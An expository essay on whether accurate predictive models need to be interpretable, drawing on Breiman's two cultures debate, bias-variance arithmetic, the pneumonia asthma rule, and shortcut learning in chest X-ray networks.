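# Do Accurate Predictive AI Models Need to Be Interpretable?

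## Predicting an outcome and explaining what it depends on

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned from data, that estimates an outcome from some inputs. A hospital may use one to estimate a patient's probability of death from age and blood tests, and a lender may use one to estimate a borrower's probability of default from payment history. Developers commonly check a model by setting aside some of the records, running the finished model on them and counting its mistakes. They can do this without knowing how the predictions depend on the inputs, which nobody knows for many of the most accurate models.

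Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. If a model is right often enough, a doctor or a regulator might reasonably use it without understanding how it works. But a model can be right for reasons that will stop holding. It could also have a hidden goal, meaning an outcome that its outputs systematically promote, that its designers did not specify and that its ordinary answers do not reveal. Whether an accurate model needs to be interpretable depends on what people want from it and on how much accuracy can establish by itself. Statisticians were arguing about both questions well before neural networks reached their present size.

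### Two goals and two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the argument its usual terms in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He described data as the output of a black box in which nature turns inputs x into responses y. People analyse such data with two goals, prediction and what Breiman called information. Prediction means finding out what the responses to future inputs will be, and information means learning how nature associates the responses with the inputs.

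One of Breiman's consulting jobs was almost purely about prediction. The US Environmental Protection Agency could not pay enough chemists to study every compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of the compound's fragments), so it wanted to predict from the spectrum alone whether a compound contained chlorine. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure. He built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, using 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000. It correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

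Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the "data modeling" culture, in which the analyst assumes that a standard model, such as a linear regression, generated the data, then estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. In the "algorithmic modeling" culture, the analyst treats the process that generated the data as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman objected that the data modelers' conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model resembles nature. The usual tests of that resemblance are weak. When he simulated seven-dimensional data with a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He thought predictive accuracy was a better test, and advised analysts to get accuracy first and then try to understand it.

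The journal printed replies with the article, including one from David Cox, a statistician at Oxford, and one from Efron at Stanford. Cox conceded that a purely empirical black box may be best for short-term economic forecasting or real-time flood forecasting, where the next case will closely resemble the recorded ones. But much prediction, he argued, concerns cases unlike any on record, such as how the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, or how a 10% cut in medical X-rays would affect American cancer rates. Forecasts of this kind become more and more tentative when made without some understanding of the underlying process. Efron objected that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient." The post office will accept any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys, he wrote, ultimately aim to identify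 causes.

In his rejoinder, Breiman fully conceded Cox's examples. But he still held that accuracy is linked to truth, telling Efron that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith one can put in the variables it picks out as important. The central technical question is how far predictive accuracy justifies that faith, and the worked example below bears on it directly.

Cox's distinction still holds. Twenty years later, Kass observed in *The Two Cultures* (2021) that testing on held-out data assumes that the test cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. He found this assumption appropriate in many business and technological settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones. A difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift, and it affects businesses too. Hoadley, another of the 2001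 commentators, worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, which redeveloped some of its core products every 18 to 24 months as their performance decayed. Breiman's answer was to gather data in the new conditions and refit. That works where someone notices the decay and can tolerate the mistakes made in the meantime.

In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (Pearl, 2020), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the modern mathematics of causation, wrote that he had at first taken Breiman to be separating descriptions of data from models of the process that generates data. On rereading the article, he saw only two styles of description, one that people can interpret and one that they cannot, and neither is causal. A regression and a black box fitted to the same records both estimate p(y | x), the distribution of y among cases in which x happens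 to have a certain value. Someone planning a policy needs p(y | do(x)), the distribution of y when somebody sets x. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause it. Pearl claims that analysts cannot answer questions about interventions from data about associations unless they add experiments, or assumptions that can take the place of experiments.

A readable model isn't necessarily a causal one. A one-line rule that predicts storms from barometer readings is easy to read, but the barometer doesn't cause the storms. Pearl does allow that interpretable models can at least potentially be read causally. His position is still closer to Breiman's than one might expect, because he thinks that once analysts have used a causal model to decide what to estimate, they can safely leave the estimating to algorithms that nobody can interpret.

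### How the two tasks differ in practice

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, compares explaining with predicting at every step of an analyst's work, from collecting the data to reporting the result. By "explaining" she means testing whether one thing causes another. She finds four differences between the two.

An explanatory model represents a causal process, while a predictive model only has to capture an association. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users of the film-rental service would rate films, illustrates the difference. The team that won the contest's 2007 and 2008 progress prizes found it useful to know which films a user had chosen to rate, whatever the ratings were. Data about actors and directors did not improve the team's best models, although the team said that the data carried a real signal. Actors and directors can therefore influence whether people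 enjoy a film even when data about them do not improve predictions of its ratings.

Explanatory and predictive models also differ in how they use theory and when their data must be available. An explanatory analyst builds the equation from a theory and keeps the variables the theory requires, as medical researchers keep smoking in their models whether or not it is statistically significant, while a predictive analyst derives the form of the equation from the data. Explanatory work tests hypotheses on past events, but a predictive model can use only what is known at the time of prediction. An equation that relates air fares to the oil price on the same day may explain fares well, but it is useless for forecasting next month's fares because nobody has next month's oil price.

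Her last difference is mathematical. Suppose that an analyst estimates a model $\hat f$ from a sample and uses it to predict a new outcome $Y$ for a case with inputs $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome for such cases. The expected squared error then splits into three parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

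The first part is noise, the variation in outcomes that would remain even if the analyst knew $f$ exactly. The middle part is squared bias. Bias is how far the model would be from the truth on average across many samples, and it comes from giving the model the wrong form. The last part is estimation variance, which is how much the fitted model would vary from one sample to the next. An analyst who wants to explain tries to reduce bias, because bias makes the model misrepresent the truth, while one who wants to predict cares only about the total and will accept some bias if it reduces variance by more.

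### When the false model predicts better

That exchange has a consequence which many people find hard to accept at first: the true model can lose. Let the outcome really follow

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \text{noise},$$

and let two analysts fit it. The first uses both inputs, so that the form of the model is correct. The second leaves $x_2$ out. Shmueli quotes a general result on when leaving inputs out lowers the expected error. For a single input, the shorter model predicts better when

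$$\sigma^2 > b_2^2 \times S,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $S$ is the part of $x_2$'s sum of squares that $x_1$ does not account for. The left side reflects what it costs to estimate one more coefficient from noisy data. The right side reflects what the model loses by doing without $x_2$, after $x_1$ has stood in for it as far as it can.

Suppose the noise variance is 4, $b_2$ is 0.5, and both inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then $x_1$ accounts for $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of the variation in $x_2$ and leaves 0.36, so $S$ is about $0.36n$ in a sample of $n$ cases. With 20 cases, the right side is $0.25 \times 7.2 = 1.8$, which is less than 4, so the false model predicts better. With 200 cases, it is $0.25 \times 72 = 18$, so the true model predicts better. The true model starts to predict better at about 44 cases.

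Calculating the three parts of the error shows why. The figures below are averages over the input values in the sample, with new outcomes drawn for each value.

| | True model, n = 20 | False model, n = 20 | True model, n = 200 | False model, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Estimation variance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
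| Total | 4.40 | 4.29 | 4.04 | 4.11 |

The false model's bias stays at 0.09 regardless of sample size. The error added by estimating the additional coefficient shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02 as the sample grows, eventually falling below that bias. The two models' total errors differ little at either sample size, because most of the error is noise that neither model can remove. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the false model: very noisy data, weak left-out effects, strongly correlated inputs, and a small sample or a narrow range in the left-out input. Many medical and social data sets meet several of these conditions.

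The model that predicts better at $n = 20$ is wrong about both $x_1$ and $x_2$ when read as an explanation. It gives $x_2$ no effect, and it overstates the effect of $x_1$, because the coefficient on $x_1$ absorbs part of the effect of $x_2$ and averages $b_1 + 0.4$. This is the problem with Breiman's reply to Efron. Breiman was surely right that a model which barely beats guessing deserves little trust as an explanation. But it doesn't follow that a model which predicts well deserves that trust, and comparing two models' accuracy cannot settle which is closer to the truth.

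Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive power as separate dimensions, and expects most models to have some of each. Ptolemy's astronomy puts the earth at the centre of the universe, but navigators used it successfully long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

The example carries over only partly to modern neural networks. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) points out that the classical tradeoff between bias and variance is sharpest in models with fewer parameters than data points. As models grow, the variance often rises until the number of parameters equals the number of data points and then falls again, so that in much larger models the total error comes down without any increase in bias, a pattern called double descent. Del Giudice concludes that such a model may represent the phenomenon quite faithfully, but in so convoluted a form that it explains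 very little to a human reader. In a few cases, researchers have found a readable algorithm inside a large, accurate network. The arithmetic above therefore gives no reason to believe that such a network represents the world incorrectly, though it does show that accuracy alone is not proof of a correct representation.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Correlated inputs cause a second difficulty, which more data of the same kind does not remove. Two inputs may be nearly identical in every record, such as readings of the same temperature from two thermometers side by side. The four formulas below predict equally well on such records, but their predictions differ once somebody changes one input by hand and leaves the other alone.

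| Formula | Output when $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 3$ | Output when $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 6 | 8 |
| $2x_2$ | 6 | 6 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 6 | 7 |
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | 6 | 11 |

Testing on data from the same source won't distinguish the four, because that data contains no cases like the one in the last column. But the choice among them matters a good deal if one thermometer breaks.

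Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but give very different accounts of what happened. He gave the example of choosing the best five inputs out of thirty for an equation. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and in general many of them produce equations with errors within 1% of the smallest. He found the same effect in more flexible models. When he removed a random 2 or 3% of the data and grew a decision tree again, he could get a quite different tree with nearly the same accuracy. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

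Breiman also found the effect in the medical records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Each record had 19 variables. Calling every patient a survivor gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard medical method, had an error rate of 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 appeared to matter most, judging by its coefficients. A regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, which is worse than calling everyone a survivor. Breiman then tried a random forest, a large collection of randomised decision trees that vote on the answer. Its error rate was 12.3%, and the variables it ranked as important were 12 and 17. Using either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The two were highly correlated, so either could substitute for the other. An analyst who deleted one would have seen almost no loss of accuracy and might have dismissed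 it as irrelevant.

Efron, who knew these data well, asked in what sense variable 12 or 17 was "important". One or other of them had turned up in 60% of his resampled versions of the data, but variable 19 had turned up in 59%. Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him on and off for a long time and that importance still had no satisfactory theoretical definition. Researchers were still running into this problem more than two decades later. Del Giudice describes a study in which Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier to tell male from female brains from the same measurements of grey matter. The five were about equally accurate, at 86 to 90%, and their scores for individual people agreed closely, but the brain regions that contributed most to the scores varied considerably between classifiers. The first version of the paper treated this variation as evidence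 against the existence of distinct male and female brain types. Del Giudice argues that this conclusion does not follow, though he does not say it is false, because classifiers trained on correlated inputs will rely on different ones whether or not there is a stable underlying difference. The researchers later acknowledged the problem and partly revised their analysis.

If many models reach the same accuracy, one of them may be simple enough for a person to understand. Some researchers argue that such a model exists for most practical problems with well-defined inputs.

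### Three questions in the word "explain"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using the word "explanation" to mean several things. In the hepatitis example, a doctor who asks for an explanation of the deaths may want to know how the outcome depends on its causes in the world, such as whether changing variable 12 in a patient would improve that patient's chances. A user of the hepatitis forest may want to know how the model's output depends on its inputs, such as whether the estimate would change if someone typed in a different value for variable 12. An engineer may want to know how the model computes that output, including which splits in which trees lead to the estimate.

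Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The outputs of the four thermometer formulas depend on $x_1$ in completely different ways, but all four were fitted to the same world, where the effect of $x_1$, if any, is the same whichever formula is used. Even someone who knew everything about the formulas could not learn from them what happens when the room warms up. Similarly, two programs can return the same output for every input, although one multiplies and the other looks the answer up in a table. For most purposes nobody needs to know which method a program uses, but it starts to matter when there are too many possible inputs to try. If a model behaves oddly on only one rare input, testing its outputs will not reveal the problem until someone tries that input, whereas a person reading the computation might find the odd rule without ever triggering it.

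Breiman measured a variable's importance by shuffling its values among patients the forest had not seen and recording how much the error rate rose. Strictly speaking, this measures only how much the forest's accuracy depends on that variable. Breiman presented it as information about nature and justified this by the forest's accuracy. The worked example shows that this inference can be unreliable.

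In *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, Molnar (2025) distinguishes using interpretability methods to learn about the data from using them to learn about the model. His example of learning about the data is a study of almond orchards, in which researchers trained random forests on fertiliser use and then extracted the effect of fertiliser on the *predicted* yield. An orchard owner who wants to know what more fertiliser would do to the actual yield still has to solve Pearl's problem. Molnar's example of learning about the model is the study of which concepts individual neurons in an image-recognition network react to. An auditor looking for a fault or a hidden goal is usually trying to learn about the model too, and can make progress without settling what causes what in the world.

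### What "interpretable" can mean

Like "explain", "interpretable" has more than one meaning. In a survey of the research, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) found that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between how models are judged and what users need. Designers train models to predict well and test them on held-out data, but users also care about fairness, legality, or good behaviour once conditions have changed. His example of the last is a classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs, so it learns to label anything orange a basketball. It would score well on held-out pictures from the same collection. The colour is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data but fails when conditions change.

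Some of the meanings he found concern transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For instance, one can prove that fitting a linear model will arrive at a single solution, but nobody can prove the same for training deep networks. A model may have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but it is too large to be simulatable.

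For that reason Lipton rejects the common view that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a single coefficient can mislead. The coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. In *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, Gelman (2021) agrees with Breiman that logistic regression with several predictors is not so easy to understand, although doctors are supposed to find it easy.

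The remaining meaning is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an opaque model's output afterwards. The method might generate a sentence, highlight the pixels that would most change the answer if altered, or pick out similar past cases. These explanations require no loss of accuracy, but they can be plausible and wrong. The highlighted pixels describe the model's behaviour only near one picture, and moving a single pixel may greatly change which ones are highlighted. When researchers train a text generator to imitate the reasons that human players gave for their moves, its sentences may not faithfully describe how the game-playing program chose its own. Another popular method fits a simple model to the predictions of the complicated one. Del Giudice warns that several simple models may copy the complicated one equally well but give different accounts of how it works, so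 the Rashomon effect recurs among the simple models.

Here, an *interpretable model* is one simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short scoring table or a sum of one-variable curves. An opaque model with a post-hoc explanation does not count.

### What an auditor can get at

An audit is a systematic search for faults or unwanted aims in a model by someone other than the people who trained it. How thorough it can be depends on what the auditor has access to. At a minimum, the auditor has a record of past predictions and what actually happened. That is enough to compute accuracy and calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration matters to anyone who has to weigh risks. For example, a doctor deciding on a dangerous treatment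 needs the probability itself to be right, not only the ranking of patients. But a model that gave each of the 155 hepatitis patients a 20.6% chance of death would be perfectly calibrated on those records without distinguishing one patient from another. Good calibration on past records also does not guarantee good calibration after a distribution shift.

*Black-box access* means being able only to send the model inputs and read its outputs. It is better than a record of past cases because the auditor can make up cases that never occurred. A single query with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$ distinguishes the four thermometer formulas, which no amount of ordinary test data could do. But there can be too many possible cases to test them all. A model with only thirty yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion, so the auditor has to guess which are worth trying.

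*White-box access* means being able to inspect and alter the model's weights and internal activity. In principle, this lets researchers study how the model computes its output, and they might find a rule that no query has triggered. But being able to inspect the parts doesn't guarantee understanding them. Breiman could look at every split of every tree in his random forests, yet he gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

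## Hospital models that were accurate for the wrong reasons

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh tried to work out which patients with pneumonia could safely recover at home. Home treatment costs far less than a hospital stay, and people with mild cases are usually more comfortable there. But about 11% of the hospital patients in the group's records had died. The group trained models to estimate each patient's risk, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the group decided they were too risky to use on patients.

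### How accurate the pneumonia models were

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The models included a formula with ten parameters and a neural network with about 600. Each record had 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

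Doctors who use such a model to send people home mostly need to know how many of the patients it labels safe will die. For each model, the researchers therefore counted the deaths among the 10% of test patients it rated safest, then the safest 20%, and so on up to 60%. At each level, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. With every model, fewer than 1.5% of the patients rated in the safest 30% died. The differences were so small that reliably distinguishing one of the other models from logistic regression would take about 450,000 patients on average.

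Overall accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, is a poor guide for this purpose. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained sets of rules on the same records. When they treated a death in the low-risk group and a false alarm (a survivor labelled high-risk) as equally bad, the rules classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but almost 10% of the patients labelled low-risk died, hardly better than the rate for all patients. When they treated a death in the low-risk group as 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the rules labelled 35% of the patients low-risk, and only 1% of those died. Overall accuracy fell to 45% because the rules labelled many survivors high-risk.

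All the patients in these records had been in hospital, so the models learned who was likely to die when treated there. To use the models to decide who could go home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ideally, they would have assigned patients to home or hospital at random, but they pointed out that this would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home.

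In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used a second set of records that was closer to what the group needed. It covered 2,287 patients, some treated at home and some in hospital. They predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an emergency such as respiratory failure that put the patient in intensive care. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

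The best neural network had an AUC of 0.863 on 686 test patients, compared with 0.851 for a set of 35 rules and 0.774 for logistic regression. Only the difference from logistic regression was statistically reliable, and it probably overstates the network's advantage. The regression had reached 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but did worse when trained on 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers had chosen its variables.

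Doctors treated 280 of the test patients at home. If they had followed the network, they would have treated 394 there. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome, so the network looked safe, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that fewer admissions could save about $1.5 billion a year across the United States. But 132 of the 394 had actually been treated in hospital, and the published counts imply that three of them had a dire outcome even with that care. The estimate assumes that the 132 would have done equally well at home, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody knows whether they would have.

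### The asthma rule

The rule learner's output was easy to read. One rule labelled patients low-risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. On one of the pneumonia data sets, the learner also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The 1990s papers do not print the asthma rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it, and Rich Caruana, the paper's first author, had worked on the original project.

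The rule reflected a real pattern in the records, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The researchers give no death rates by type of care, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, in which case the asthma patients in a database of hospital patients would have been less ill to begin with. On either explanation, the death rate was low because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous.

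An example with invented numbers shows how a correct estimate can cause harm. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 9,000 without. The hospital puts everyone with asthma in intensive care and everyone else on an ordinary ward. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the hospital sent the asthma patients home, which it has never done.

| Group and treatment | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
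|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| No asthma, ordinary ward | 9,000 | 11% | 990 |
| Asthma, sent home | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. It will also pass any test on held-out records from the same hospital. Suppose the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%. All 1,000 asthma patients go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50.

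The model correctly estimated p(death | asthma), which was 5% under the old treatment. But the hospital needed the risk of death if it sent asthma patients home, which Pearl would write as p(death | asthma, do(home)). That risk was 20%, and the records had no cases from which to estimate it. A million more records of the same kind would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

Refitting the model after the deaths would raise its estimate to 20%, and the hospital would resume admitting asthma patients. But if the hospital put them in intensive care again, their death rate would return to 5%, and the next refit would reintroduce the mistake.

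### Why the group rejected the neural networks

Caruana and colleagues were certain that if the rules had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks had learned it too. The logistic regression had also learned it, but that model had a single coefficient for asthma, which the researchers could set to zero or change from negative to positive. They could also have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients.

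The researchers worried most about patterns they hadn't noticed. For example, doctors might also have treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively. A network would then learn that pregnancy lowers risk, and doctors relying on it would send pregnant women home. The researchers had no evidence that this had happened, but with an opaque model they could not list such patterns and check them. They had planned a clinical trial, and they decided to go forward only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, even if that meant losing some accuracy.

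Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to avoid that cost. They fitted a model of the following form to the 14,199 hospital patients:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that gives a risk score for every value of one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a coloured chart that does the same for a pair of inputs. To find a patient's risk, a doctor reads one score off each curve and chart, adds them up and converts the total to a probability. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The finished model had 46 curves and ten charts.

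The readable model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for another collection of decision trees. The results table includes no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the old network's lead over logistic regression on these records at about 0.02, so the readable model roughly matched it.

The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. So did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since patients with these conditions may get earlier or more aggressive care. Another odd curve led them to discover that the database recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients, because it used zero for both normal and missing values.

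The researchers could read the curves but could not tell from them which were true. Estimated risk jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance. The second might reflect how doctors treat the very old, or be an accident of fitting the model. Caruana and colleagues warned readers not to interpret the curves causally.

Finding a bad curve also doesn't show what should replace it. If the researchers delete the asthma curve, asthma no longer affects the model's predictions, but in the invented example asthma patients at home have nearly twice the risk of the others. Somebody with medical knowledge has to draw the replacement. Deleting the variable and refitting the model creates another problem, because a correlated input such as wheezing may absorb part of asthma's effect.

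An auditor with only black-box access could probably have found the asthma rule in the neural network too, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. Repeating this for all 46 variables is quick, but a variable's effect may depend on the rest of the patient's record, and pairs of variables alone give 1,035 combinations to check. Researchers have since planted flaws in clinical models to test whether auditors can find them through queries alone.

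The asthma case is therefore weaker evidence for readable models than its fame suggests. It is much stronger evidence against relying on test accuracy, because the accuracy figures showed no sign of a problem. To find the problem, someone who knew about asthma had to see how the model used that information.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Trying the inputs one by one is much less useful with images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The most accurate network, trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, had an AUC of 0.931 on new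 X-rays from those two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Only about 40 of the Indiana X-rays had pneumonia, so the second figure is imprecise, but the drop was too large to put down to chance.

The two training hospitals had very different patients. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. As a result, in the combined collection, Mount Sinai supplied roughly 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia but only 20% of those without.

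Suppose someone ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one without looking at the lungs, and then draws one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random. The first has a 0.92 probability of coming from Mount Sinai, and the second has a 0.80 probability of coming from NIH. Both happen with probability 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74, and the ranking is then right. With probability 0.25, the two X-rays come from the same hospital, and the ranking is right half the time. The AUC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

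Knowing the hospital is therefore an excellent shortcut on the combined data, but it is useless in Indiana, where every X-ray comes from the same hospital network. To see whether a neural network could use this shortcut, Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai.

They then selected training X-rays to vary how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, accuracy rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This experiment is the best evidence that the network was using the shortcut, and it did not require inspecting the network's weights.

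The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many developers collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same sources and below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. To find out why, they used heat maps and a second kind of network that redrew X-rays to look more or less like COVID-19 cases. Both methods highlighted features outside the lungs, including text printed on the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

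### What heat maps can show

Heat maps are post-hoc explanations. The simplest kind highlights the individual pixels that most affect a network's output. Another common kind, Grad-CAM, highlights larger regions using the activity of one of the network's later layers.

Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that identified which hospital an image came from, and the maps highlighted the corners of the images. Technicians often place a small metal marker there to show left and right, and the markers differed between hospitals. The researchers could follow up this useful clue in other ways, but a doctor who sees one heat map beside one diagnosis usually cannot, and has to trust the map.

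In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps deserve that trust. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so any explanation of that learning should change completely. The simplest maps and Grad-CAM did change, but some other methods kept producing almost the same picture. Those methods were largely tracing the edges of objects in the image, and their maps would have looked just as convincing for an untrained network.

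Passing that test does not make a map accurate. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared heat maps with the areas that radiologists had outlined as diseased. All seven methods located disease less well than a radiologist did, and they did especially badly when the diseased area was small or had a complicated shape. These results are hard to interpret because a map that misses the diseased area may misrepresent what the network used, or it may correctly show that the network used something else.

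Even a faithful heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction. If the map highlights a lung, the network may have detected fluid or the way one hospital's scanner renders soft tissue. Partly because of such problems, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would rather replace opaque models in important decisions than explain them.

### What data from elsewhere can reveal

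Data from another hospital showed that something was wrong with the X-ray networks, but finding out what took further experiments, because a drop in accuracy can have several causes. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023) gives results for four standard networks on a public collection of children's X-rays and on X-rays from a hospital in Hainan, China. One network scored 0.19 lower on the Hainan images, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the Hainan doctors had used a more demanding procedure to diagnose each child's pneumonia as bacterial or viral. The networks may have relied on shortcuts in the public collection, or the Hainan task may have been harder.

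The same kind of test would probably have missed the asthma problem. The pneumonia records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and patients with asthma at another hospital would have had the same low death rate if its doctors treated asthma the same way. Only records of asthma patients treated at home could have contradicted the rule.

DeGrave and colleagues similarly warned that testing an X-ray network at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. For example, if staff everywhere use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, a network that recognises portable X-rays will appear to detect serious illness everywhere, but it will miss seriously ill patients who can still walk to the X-ray room. They concluded that developers should have to examine what a network relies on before doctors use it, even if it has passed tests at other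 hospitals.

The X-ray studies are several years old, and their networks were much smaller than today's and trained for a single task. Developers also know about these shortcuts and have methods for reducing them. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on a related problem, in which networks use signs of a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. The methods made error rates more equal between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often disappeared at other hospitals.

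Large general-purpose models have a different version of the problem. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on standard sets of medical questions, many of which come with an image. The models often chose the right answer with the image removed, and trivial changes to the wording could change their answers. Their high scores therefore did not establish that they could read the images. The study tested the models on exam questions rather than patients, and newer models have since replaced them. But it shows that size alone does not prevent models from using shortcuts, and that high scores on a standard test can hide those shortcuts.

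### When tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should be willing to use models nobody understands, as they have always done with some treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still unclear. Doctors have also relied on confident theories of disease to choose treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this patchy, choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one can do patients more harm than good. He recommends that regulators restrict each model to specific tasks on which it has proved accurate and reliable.

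Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, takes a similar view in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI. He says that "judicious testing should be enough", as it is for the many common drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. He makes an exception for automated decisions such as those about loans, bail and job interviews, where he thinks the law should require a causal explanation.

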